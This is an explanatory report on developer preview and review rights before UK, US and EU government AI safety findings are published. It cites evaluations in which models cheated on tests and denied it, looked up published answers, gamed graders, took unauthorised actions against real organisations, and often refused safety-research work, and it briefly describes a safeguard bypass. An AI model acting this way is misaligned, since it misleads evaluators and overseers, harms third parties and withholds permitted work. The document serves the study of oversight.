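# Developer review and right of reply before government AI safety findings are published

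## Who tests AI models for governments, and what review before publication means

Several governments run bodies, here called *state evaluators*, that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and for weak protection against misuse. The company that built the model is its *developer*, or lab, and a *finding* is any result or conclusion about the model that the evaluator could publish. The developer may get a *preview*, which means seeing a finding or a draft before publication. Depending on its agreement with the evaluator or, more rarely, on the law, what the developer can do with a preview ranges from only reading it to stopping publication.

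### The state evaluators

The UK set up the first government body for testing AI models in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the labs' goodwill. Outsiders can also interrupt its access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American labs to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had done their own reviews, and access did not resume for 17 days.

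Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. During 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, though the old name still appears on some of its pages. CAISI also depends on companies taking part voluntarily. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million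 a year, about an eighth of AISI's, based on figures in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Neither body needs a developer's permission to test a model when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights in June 2026. A developer in Z.ai's position cannot withhold access, so it has little to bargain with over the report.

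*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is not enough to tell whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. The Office can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) and can ask for source code. Its request must set a deadline and state the fines for refusal. Those fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the powers apply from 2 August 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Article 92 does not address publication.

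These bodies compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In 2026 they finished their first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and keep logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is advisory and gives no member a right to test models.

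### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a lab called Northlight plans to release a model called Tern in two months, and a government evaluator without legal powers wants to test it first. The lab and the model are invented, but most of the procedure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of testing.

The two sides begin by agreeing on access. Northlight has given Tern *safeguards*, measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training it to refuse or filtering requests and answers. An evaluator wants to test the model with the safeguards on, to see how well they work, and with them off, to see what an attacker would gain by breaking them. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version meant for the public, and for the means to fine-tune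 it (give it extra training). NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

Northlight has more leverage at this stage than at any later one. It chooses which versions to hand over and for how long, and it can make its cooperation conditional on publication terms. It probably obtained any veto it has over the report at this stage, before there were any results.

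A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out what it can do. AISI's testers reword prompts, adjust settings such as temperature (which governs how varied the answers are), fine-tune the model on similar tasks and break its safeguards. They also build *scaffolding*, software that gives the model tools such as internet access or queries it repeatedly. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Tuning the methods on the same tasks that are later scored can inflate the results, so AISI keeps practice tasks and scored tasks separate.

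Northlight's engineers know Tern best. AISI wants regular technical discussions with a model's engineers before and during testing, where they can advise on elicitation and share the results of their internal tests. These discussions improve the testing but also give the developer a chance to steer it. Evaluators want some protection in return, such as a guarantee that the developer will not log the test sessions.

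Northlight also sets the launch date, which determines how much time there is for testing. In AISI's scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two testing by hand, and the most thorough studies, with outside experts or human volunteers, can take several more weeks.

The evaluator then shows Northlight its results before the launch. Companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Sharing results early would therefore make sense even if developers had no say over what was published. Northlight may dispute a result, ask for a rerun or repair the fault. A repair complicates the report because the evaluator then has a true finding about a version of Tern that will never go on sale.

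AISI staff write much of the draft report before they set up the model. They write and review the background, the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. They call this preregistration, after the scientific practice of committing to an analysis before seeing the data. It should leave less room to soften a conclusion afterwards, no matter who asks. After testing, staff fill in the numbers and judgements, and Northlight may have rights over the resulting text.

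The last step is deciding whether to publish. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. Its first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour names such as red and purple, so readers could not tell which company's model had which weakness (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). By 2026 the institute was naming at least some models. It reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

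### Six powers over the text

Say that the draft on Tern contains this sentence:

> Testers got past Tern's safeguards within four hours by disguising requests as error reports, and the model then completed 31 of 50 cyber-attack tasks.

Real findings can be just as unwelcome. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five leading models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A developer facing such a finding could have any of six powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

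*Notice* means only that Northlight learns in advance that the report is coming, and perhaps what it says. The sentence still reaches the public unchanged, but Northlight gains time to brief its customers, write a statement or fix the flaw.

A *factual-accuracy check* gives the developer a limited period to point out errors of fact, while the evaluator decides what to change. Suppose Northlight reads the transcripts that the evaluator has shared and notices that the automatic grader passed four tasks which Tern never finished. It also dislikes "got past" and would prefer "partly circumvented". The evaluator rechecks the four tasks and concedes them, but keeps its verb, since the testers did get through:

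> Testers got past Tern's safeguards within four hours by disguising requests as error reports, and the model then completed 27 of 50 cyber-attack tasks.

With a *published reply*, or right of reply, the finding stands and the developer's answer appears with it or at the same time. Next to the sentence about Tern, the public reads another:

> Northlight responds that it blocked this method before release, and that the tasks are easier than real attacks.

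Readers now have two accounts and, unless the evaluator has retested the model, not much to help them choose.

A *request for delay* can change how useful a finding is even if its wording stays the same. If the evaluator waits a month to publish while Northlight repairs the flaw, users are safer, and the evaluator can add that the method no longer works. But that month might also push publication past the launch, when customers have already signed up. The evaluator can refuse the request. If it agrees, the finding is under an *embargo*, a period in which some parties know the finding and the public does not.

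A *redaction right* lets the developer have certain kinds of information removed. If the right covers only details that would help an attacker, the public reads:

> Testers got past Tern's safeguards within four hours, using a method we have withheld. The model then completed 31 of 50 cyber-attack tasks.

If it covers anything "commercially sensitive", the public might be left with:

> Testers got past some of Tern's safeguards.

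Both versions are true, but only the first lets a reader judge how bad the problem is.

*Consent* means the evaluator may publish only if the developer approves. If Northlight refuses, the public can't read the report and may not know it exists. AISI, for example, gives each pre-release exercise a code name to keep it secret beyond the testing team, so a blocked report on one could go unnoticed.

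The ranking is rough. A delay without an end date works as a veto, and so does a redaction right broad enough to remove the main result. A successful accuracy check changes the evaluator's text and a reply does not, but a reply ranks higher because the developer can publish its own words whether or not the evaluator agrees with them. Agreements can also combine several of these powers, so it is useful to find out who makes the final decision under each agreement.

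### The two concerns

An evaluator working without outside review can publish false findings. AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because graders make mistakes and better elicitation might have drawn more out of the model. The developer knows the model and has its own test results, so it may be the outsider most likely to spot an error. The no-logging guarantee makes errors harder to spot, because a developer with no record of the test sessions cannot check the draft against them unless the evaluator shares its own records.

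A state evaluator can also publish something dangerous, such as a working jailbreak (a trick that defeats safeguards) for a widely used model. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's aims and methods, but would withhold hazardous test data and details of jailbreaks. A state evaluator can itself decide what to withhold, with advice from its country's security agencies, so the danger is a good reason to consult the developer but a weaker reason to give it control over publication.

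The opposite concern is that an evaluator who needs the developer's approval may end up publishing nothing. Northlight has a product to sell and no reason to block a flattering report, so it would mainly use a veto to block the findings that buyers and legislators most need. Even if each published report were accurate, together they could make AI models look safer than the evaluator knows them to be.

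When findings go unpublished, the developer may not be the reason. CAISI stopped publishing its safety assessments in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. CAISI still issues guidance on methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI help, and announced the request in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

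### Why a government's finding is different

Private groups also test AI models, and both concerns apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) responds to a weakness particular to the private market, which is that companies either produce the safety evaluations themselves or select the vendor. A developer can refuse a state evaluator that lacks legal powers, but it cannot choose a more agreeable one in the same government.

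A state evaluator's finding also carries official authority. The UK government presents AISI's report on trends in AI as a "clear, authoritative picture" and uses it to inform policy. Northlight's customers might ignore a rival's benchmark, but if a government department said that Tern's safeguards fail within four hours, the company could lose contracts and its share price could move. Public agencies in particular would find it awkward to keep buying Tern. A wrong number would do the same damage as a right one until somebody corrected it. Outsiders may be unable to correct it, because AISI keeps details of its methods confidential and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

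Because government findings carry this weight, the developer can argue that fairness requires a chance to respond before publication. In many legal systems, a public body may have to let people respond before it penalises them or criticises them in an official report. It is less clear how far that duty would apply to AI safety findings. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute called itself "not a regulator", gave its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and left release decisions to the companies. On those terms its findings don't bind Northlight, so Northlight has a weaker claim to a hearing than it would against the EU AI Office, whose evaluations can lead to a fine. Customers may react the same way to a finding that Tern is unsafe, whichever body publishes it.

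## What labs are shown before state evaluators publish

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them, so what a developer sees before publication depends mainly on the terms of those agreements. Most of the terms are secret, so outsiders have to rely on official announcements, NIST's standard contract for joint research, and the evaluators' reports, a few of which mention what the developer saw in advance.

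### The American agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding that promised the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to advise both companies on making their models safer. NIST did not say what either side could publish. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so compliance with any publication clause would be voluntary.

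CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST disclosed this in May 2026, when it announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It listed their purposes as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how countries compare. It did not list informing the public, or say whether the renegotiation had changed any rule about publishing. Whether the rules changed is less pressing for now because CAISI's public reports have stopped.

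The companies have added little. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which probe a model for misuse and unexpected behaviour. The two will develop shared datasets and workflows. Microsoft promises to "share what we learn" but does not say who would approve the text.

A White House framework for testing frontier models might contain rules about drafts. Officials finalised it in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the administration in September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release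 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### NIST's 30-day review

NIST publishes the contract it commonly uses for research with companies, the Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA). Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, and the company can also contribute money.

Article 6.5 of NIST's template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) gives each side 30 days to review the text before the other publishes anything about the project's data or inventions. The review has the narrow purpose of ensuring that the text does not inadvertently include proprietary information or an invention not yet protected by a patent. Proprietary information means confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company developed at its own expense. It excludes anything NIST already knew, worked out independently or received from someone else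 without a duty of confidentiality. The company must mark the material as proprietary when it hands it over, and NIST then needs written consent to disclose it.

This is a preview with a limited redaction right. If CAISI had tested Northlight's model Tern under such a contract, Northlight could insist that NIST remove a description of a safety filter that it had supplied in confidence. It could not use the clause to change "got past" to "partly circumvented". During the 30 days, Northlight might well point out the four tasks that the grader had wrongly passed, and NIST would presumably want to know. But the clause does not oblige NIST to correct factual errors or print a reply. The score also seems to fall outside the definition of proprietary information, because the government's testers produced it.

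Under the same clause, Northlight would also have to give NIST 30 days before putting the results in its own launch materials. If the tests finished a week before the launch and both sides used their full time, neither could publish until about three weeks after Tern went on sale.

If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is proprietary, the people who signed the contract try to settle it. If they can't, either side may end the contract immediately. The template provides no outside arbiter, but it does limit the company's control. NIST decides, after consulting the company, what the law requires it to release. Government employees also keep their legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report dangers to an inspector general, so a company could not use the publication clause to stop them from doing so.

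A sample CRADA that NIST drew up in 2026, for a consortium on measuring food safety and nutrition, gives members a much stronger power over what NIST discloses. Members again get at least 30 days to check a publication for proprietary information. A separate clause covers information that NIST generates using a member's contributions. If that information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from a company, NIST may not disclose it to any third party for five years without the member's written permission. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) describes protection of up to five years as a general feature of these contracts.

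In an AI agreement, such a clause could matter more than the 30-day review. Northlight could argue that the results on Tern's safeguards are confidential commercial information, and that CAISI obtained them only by using Northlight's model. If it won that argument, it would have a near-veto for five years, by which time Tern would probably be obsolete. The clause matters less in the food consortium, whose members expect to exchange no proprietary information, while AI evaluators often need unreleased models and details of how the safeguards work.

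It is not publicly known whether any of CAISI's AI agreements use either clause. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and in 2026 it used only the word "agreements". A non-binding memorandum differs from a CRADA, which is governed by US law and requires the company to indemnify the government. Microsoft describes joint research of the kind CRADAs are meant for, but does not say what kind of agreement it signed. The template also lets the parties write exceptions into an appendix, so knowing that a lab had signed a CRADA would not be enough to tell what it could do with a draft.

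### The British agreements

UK AISI presents its work with the labs as voluntary collaboration. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* refers to "our respective agreements" with the two institutes. Microsoft announced its agreement with AISI alongside the American one. The AISI agreement covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. None of these accounts sets out a right to see a draft.

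A developer that dislikes AISI's publication terms can withhold its next model instead of negotiating. Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. There is no sign that a dispute over publication caused this, and the White House reportedly asked American labs that month to hold new models back from AISI. But Anthropic's decision shows that AISI cannot count on getting a model even from a company that had previously given it unusually deep access.

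For both countries, the terms that remain unpublished include:

- whether the developer sees the draft or only the results, and how long it has to respond
- what it can have removed, and who decides whether a passage is confidential
- whether the evaluator must print a reply, or wait while the developer fixes a flaw
- whether the report needs the developer's consent
- whether the evaluator may name the model, and whether it may reveal that a developer has pulled out.

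The answers may well differ between companies. METR, a private evaluator, has published some of its equivalent terms, so such terms don't have to be confidential.

### What the published reports show

The clearest official statements about what developers see in advance come from late 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each that named the model. The institutes say their staff tested Sonnet for a limited period before its release on 22 October and gave Anthropic their findings before that date. The technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out on 19 November, so Anthropic knew the findings at least four weeks before the public did. The institutes say OpenAI also received the findings on o1 before it released the model on 5 December, and the public report followed later that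 month. They do not say in these statements whether either company also read a draft report. The four-week gap in Anthropic's case could have included a formal review, but it could just as easily have been the time it took to write up the results.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a result was left out of the reports. Both institutes examined Sonnet's biological capabilities but published only the American results, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes. MLex does not give a reason. The British results might have been too sensitive or unfinished, or Anthropic might have objected.

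Evaluators still published some unwelcome results after developers had seen them in advance. Raconteur reported that AISI had found several ways to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an article advising companies on how to choose AI suppliers. Those readers are potential customers, so a developer would care how a report that names it is worded. A joint report might be harder to soften than a single institute's, since the developer would have to persuade two governments. The developer probably has more influence earlier, when it sets the terms of access.

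UK AISI was the only evaluator behind its 2026 post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

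AISI qualifies these results heavily. The simulated network had no active defenders, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and the model failed to complete a second simulation based on industrial equipment. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A developer worried about its reputation might well ask for such qualifications, but a careful tester would include them anyway. AISI does not say in the post whether Anthropic saw a draft, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had any part in the qualifications.

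Two UK AISI reports on tests for *misalignment*, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, also lack a note about developer review. The institute placed models in simulated jobs at an AI lab and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and describes the work as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". The fuller account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. The tests found no sabotage by any of the four models, though two of Anthropic's often refused to help with safety research.

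The case study does disclose another kind of influence, which is that the access a developer grants can change a comparison between models even if the developer never sees the draft. AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. In 17.1 percent of cases where it reasoned before answering, the pre-release Opus 4.5 brought up, without prompting, the possibility that it was in a test. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues warn that they had less visibility into that model, which also wrote less text when using tools. Without the warning, a reader might have concluded that GPT-5 was less suspicious of tests than Claude.

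### Results without a name, or in the lab's own words

A state evaluator can avoid much of the argument over wording by not naming the models. AISI did this with the colour-coded models of May 2024 and again in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which tracks AI progress across many anonymised models. Raconteur contrasts AISI's two detailed evaluations of named models with its work on 22 anonymised ones, which involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get the models to perform illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and the testers recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours.

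Results are easier to publish when the models are anonymous, because no company can lose a customer over them. If the results would otherwise go unpublished, a government still learns something useful from the finding that every model failed. NIST does something similar in its food consortium, where each member's results appear under a code. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't learn from anonymous results which is safer, and a company with good safeguards shares the blame with one that has neglected them. Readers might also work out which model is which from a chart that plots scores against release dates, since there are only a few leading labs.

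A developer has less reason to contest individual sentences in a report that keeps models anonymous, because anonymity is what it most wants. It can still influence whether its model appears at all. If Northlight persuaded the evaluator to leave Tern out of a chart of 22 anonymous models, the public would see a chart of 21 and have no reason to suspect an omission. A missing report would be easier to notice in a series that names each model.

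The developer has most control when it publishes the results itself, whether in a blog post or in a *system card*, the document a lab issues with a new model to describe its abilities and how it was tested. For example, AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic writes that the government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and that it used the findings to strengthen its defences. UK AISI published a short post on the same day and referred readers to the companies' websites for the details.

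Anthropic admitted to real weaknesses, so this form of publication has some value. But the company decided which ones to describe, and it could present each as a problem that the collaboration had helped to fix. An outsider who reads only the developer's text cannot check whether it left out a worse finding. In this case the state evaluator, rather than the lab, needs a preview to make sure its work is described fairly. NIST's standard contract would give the evaluator 30 days, but only to look for confidential material. If the lab's account were misleading, the evaluator could still publish its own, provided its agreement allows that.

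### The international network's advice

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers disclosure in the 2026 guidance from the network of state evaluators. Its default is openness, so evaluators should report a test's aims and methods, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty in the results. For instance, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. Details like these let outside researchers find mistakes, which would make evaluators less dependent on the developer to check their work.

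ISED recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse the model. Governments, other evaluators in the network and independent oversight bodies may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models, so they may see more than anyone else outside the evaluator.

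Developers may also care about what evaluators share privately with the network of AI safety institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) raises the concern that AI companies would stop giving the British and American institutes information if the institutes passed it on too freely. It recommends that, by default, the two institutes not share pre-release test results with the network until the model is out, and that they decide case by case after that. A company that had won control over public reports might therefore want a say in private ones as well.

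The guidance and NIST's standard contract give different reasons for removing something from a report. ISED would have evaluators withhold dangerous data, jailbreak methods, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. The 30-day review in NIST's contract protects patents and confidential business information. In the report on Tern, evaluators following the guidance would withhold the trick of disguising requests as error reports, while the NIST clause would let Northlight remove a confidential description of its filter. An evaluator could reasonably allow both removals, but neither document gives a developer grounds to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing.

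The guidance also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. AISI partly did this in its work on misalignment, acknowledging that it collaborated with Anthropic and built its test environment on Petri, a tool Anthropic released. Souly and colleagues add that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, also ran the simulated scenarios. However, the guidance contains no advice on developer review, including whether to show a developer the draft, how long to allow for comments, or who should have the last word. Nor does it specifically ask evaluators to disclose that a developer edited the text, though readers might reasonably expect a declaration of interests to mention this.

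## Correcting errors before publication

The main accuracy argument for a preview is that the developer knows things about a test that the evaluator often cannot see, such as which version of the model was answering, which filters were running, and how its engineers get the best performance from the model. How much a preview improves accuracy depends on whether the evaluator would have found the mistakes anyway, and on whether the developer also reports mistakes that make its model look better.

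### Errors a developer can catch

An evaluator that reaches a model through an API has to trust the developer about which snapshot it is testing, so it may test the wrong version without knowing it. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final version and are available earlier, but it says how similar they need to be is still an open question. No state evaluator appears to have reported such a mix-up, but Northlight could replace Tern with a newer snapshot halfway through the tests, and the evaluator might never find out unless Northlight mentioned it.

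The evaluator also has to know which safeguards were on. In a July 2026 cyber test, AISI deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and gave the models internet access. Some of the AI agents then took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In its incident report, AISI said that the public does not get the models in this form. Without that statement, readers would have had a false picture of the products even if every other detail was right. A model can also look safer than it is if a filter that the evaluator believes is off is still running, because the model then refuses tasks it could have done. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 test transcripts, found refusals among the quality problems, along with faults in how models used their tools.

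Some valid test settings can still change a score. One is the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score at 10 million tokens fairly measures what the model does with that budget, but it would be an error to call it the model's limit.

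OpenAI is most concerned about the harness, its term for the scaffolding around a model. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves relevant information as a task gets longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent.

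Such advice can improve a test, but it can also skew its results. A harness suited to one company's models could make a comparison with another company's models unfair, and OpenAI accepts that comparisons need a shared harness or a fixed set of them. OpenAI also warns that a test of safeguards can overstate a problem if the attacker's budget is too large. Advice about the harness or the budget could be correct in a given case, but the evaluator has to judge it while knowing less about the model than OpenAI does.

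Sometimes the test itself is broken. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Without the alert, the institute might have mistaken the model's failure for a lack of skill.

CAISI found faults in its own tests that made models look more capable than they were. It had left the answer to one hacking challenge in a configuration file that the models could read. In a software repair test, it had left internet access on so that models could install packages. OpenAI's o3 used it to look up how the real programmers had fixed the bug. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found published solutions online three times and o3 did so once.

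Graders make mistakes too. In another CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and it got credit because the automatic grader checked only whether the server was down. The answer key can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in a tax benchmark and rescored the same responses from three models. All three scores rose, and the gap between two of the models shrank from 14 cases to four.

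A developer has reason to look for grading mistakes that count against it. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for disallowed content, it investigated one of the results and traced it to requests to translate such content, which its policies permit. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI is well placed to give it because it knows its own policies. But companies are less likely to investigate a good score so closely.

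Other disputes over grading are about judgement, and no accuracy check can settle them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts
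- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer that preferred one of them could present its preference as a correction, so the evaluator needs to decide whether a disagreement is about facts before accepting a change.

Only the developer can answer some questions. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks, but Anthropic said it had not, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR thinks the high scores were probably legitimate, because the model is also good at similar tasks, but an evaluator without access to the training data cannot check the company's answer.

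### Who has caught the errors so far

Evaluators found most of these faults themselves. CAISI built an AI tool to search its test logs for cheating, and staff checked the successful cases by hand. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating remains in the results. The review is necessary because models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of test runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

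METR also disclosed a statistical mistake in its method, which fits a curve to each model's results to estimate how success falls as tasks get longer. An unnecessary penalty term had made the curves too shallow, and removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The mistake had tended to overstate time horizons for the strongest models and understate them for the weakest, so the developers of those models would have had opposite reasons to complain.

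When developers did help, they mostly did so before there was a draft. For the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness, two versions of the model and access to its unedited reasoning. OpenAI also reviewed the finished text, but METR understood this as a check for confidential material. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

Published evidence may understate how useful it is to share drafts, since the public rarely hears about mistakes fixed before publication. Still, an evaluator could get much of the benefit without showing the developer its conclusions. It could send Northlight a list of the settings it used, the version it believes it tested and the transcripts of disputed tasks, and ask whether anything is wrong. Northlight's engineers could check these without knowing whether the evaluator will write "got past" or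 "partly circumvented". They would also have more time to answer if the evaluator asked during the tests.

### When only one kind of error gets corrected

Suppose Northlight notices the four tasks that the grader wrongly passed and also finds that a faulty tool made Tern fail six tasks it could have done. Reporting the grading mistake would make Tern look safer, but reporting the faulty tool would make it look more dangerous. If Northlight keeps quiet about the tool, nobody is likely to find out that it knew.

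This example uses invented numbers to show how this affects published scores. An evaluator gives each model a risk score, and the errors in those scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the scores therefore overstate the risk and half understate it. Developers get 80 percent of the overstatements fully corrected and mention none of the understatements.

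The typical error here is the root-mean-square error: square the errors, average the squares and take the square root. Before review the average square is 10² = 100, and overstatements and understatements contribute 50 each. Review leaves the 50 from the understatements alone and cuts the 50 from the overstatements to 10:

√(50 + 10) = √60 ≈ 7.7 points

The average error shows whether scores lean in one direction. With this distribution, an overstatement averages about 8 points. Since only half the scores are overstatements, they add about 4 points to the overall average, and understatements subtract about 4. After review, the remaining fifth of the overstatements add only 0.8:

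0.8 − 4.0 = −3.2 points

If developers got 80 percent of errors in both directions corrected, the typical error would be √(10 + 10) = √20 ≈ 4.5 points, and the average error would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The last two columns of the table illustrate the effect on decisions if a government acts whenever a score crosses a fixed danger line. They cover one model whose true score is 5 points below the line and another whose true score is 5 points above it.

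| | Typical error | Average error | Safer model scored above the line | More dangerous model scored below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 80% of overstatements corrected | 7.7 | −3.2 | 6% | 31% |
| 80% of all errors corrected | 4.5 | 0 | 6% | 6% |

One-sided review prevents most false alarms but no missed dangers. For a customer deciding whether to buy a single model, the reviewed score is still closer to the truth on average. But a government that wants to know how risky the industry is as a whole may be worse off, because random errors tend to cancel when it averages many scores, while a bias in one direction does not. If the errors are independent, the average of 20 unreviewed scores would typically be off by about 2.2 points, and the average of 20 one-sidedly reviewed scores by about 3.6. Readers could correct for the bias by adding 3.2 points to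 every score, but nobody outside the process would know the right figure.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, provides some evidence of how companies respond to draft scores. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers asked ten companies to contest any score they thought incorrect. Eight did, disputing an average of 8.75 scores each, and the average total score rose by 1.25 points. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave companies a week to respond, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, partly because companies disclosed more.

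These increases are consistent with one-sided reporting but don't prove it. Researchers searching public documents are more likely to overlook a disclosure than to imagine one, so even honest companies' corrections would mostly raise their scores. The 2023 figures also suggest that companies don't get every change they request when the evaluator makes the final decision.

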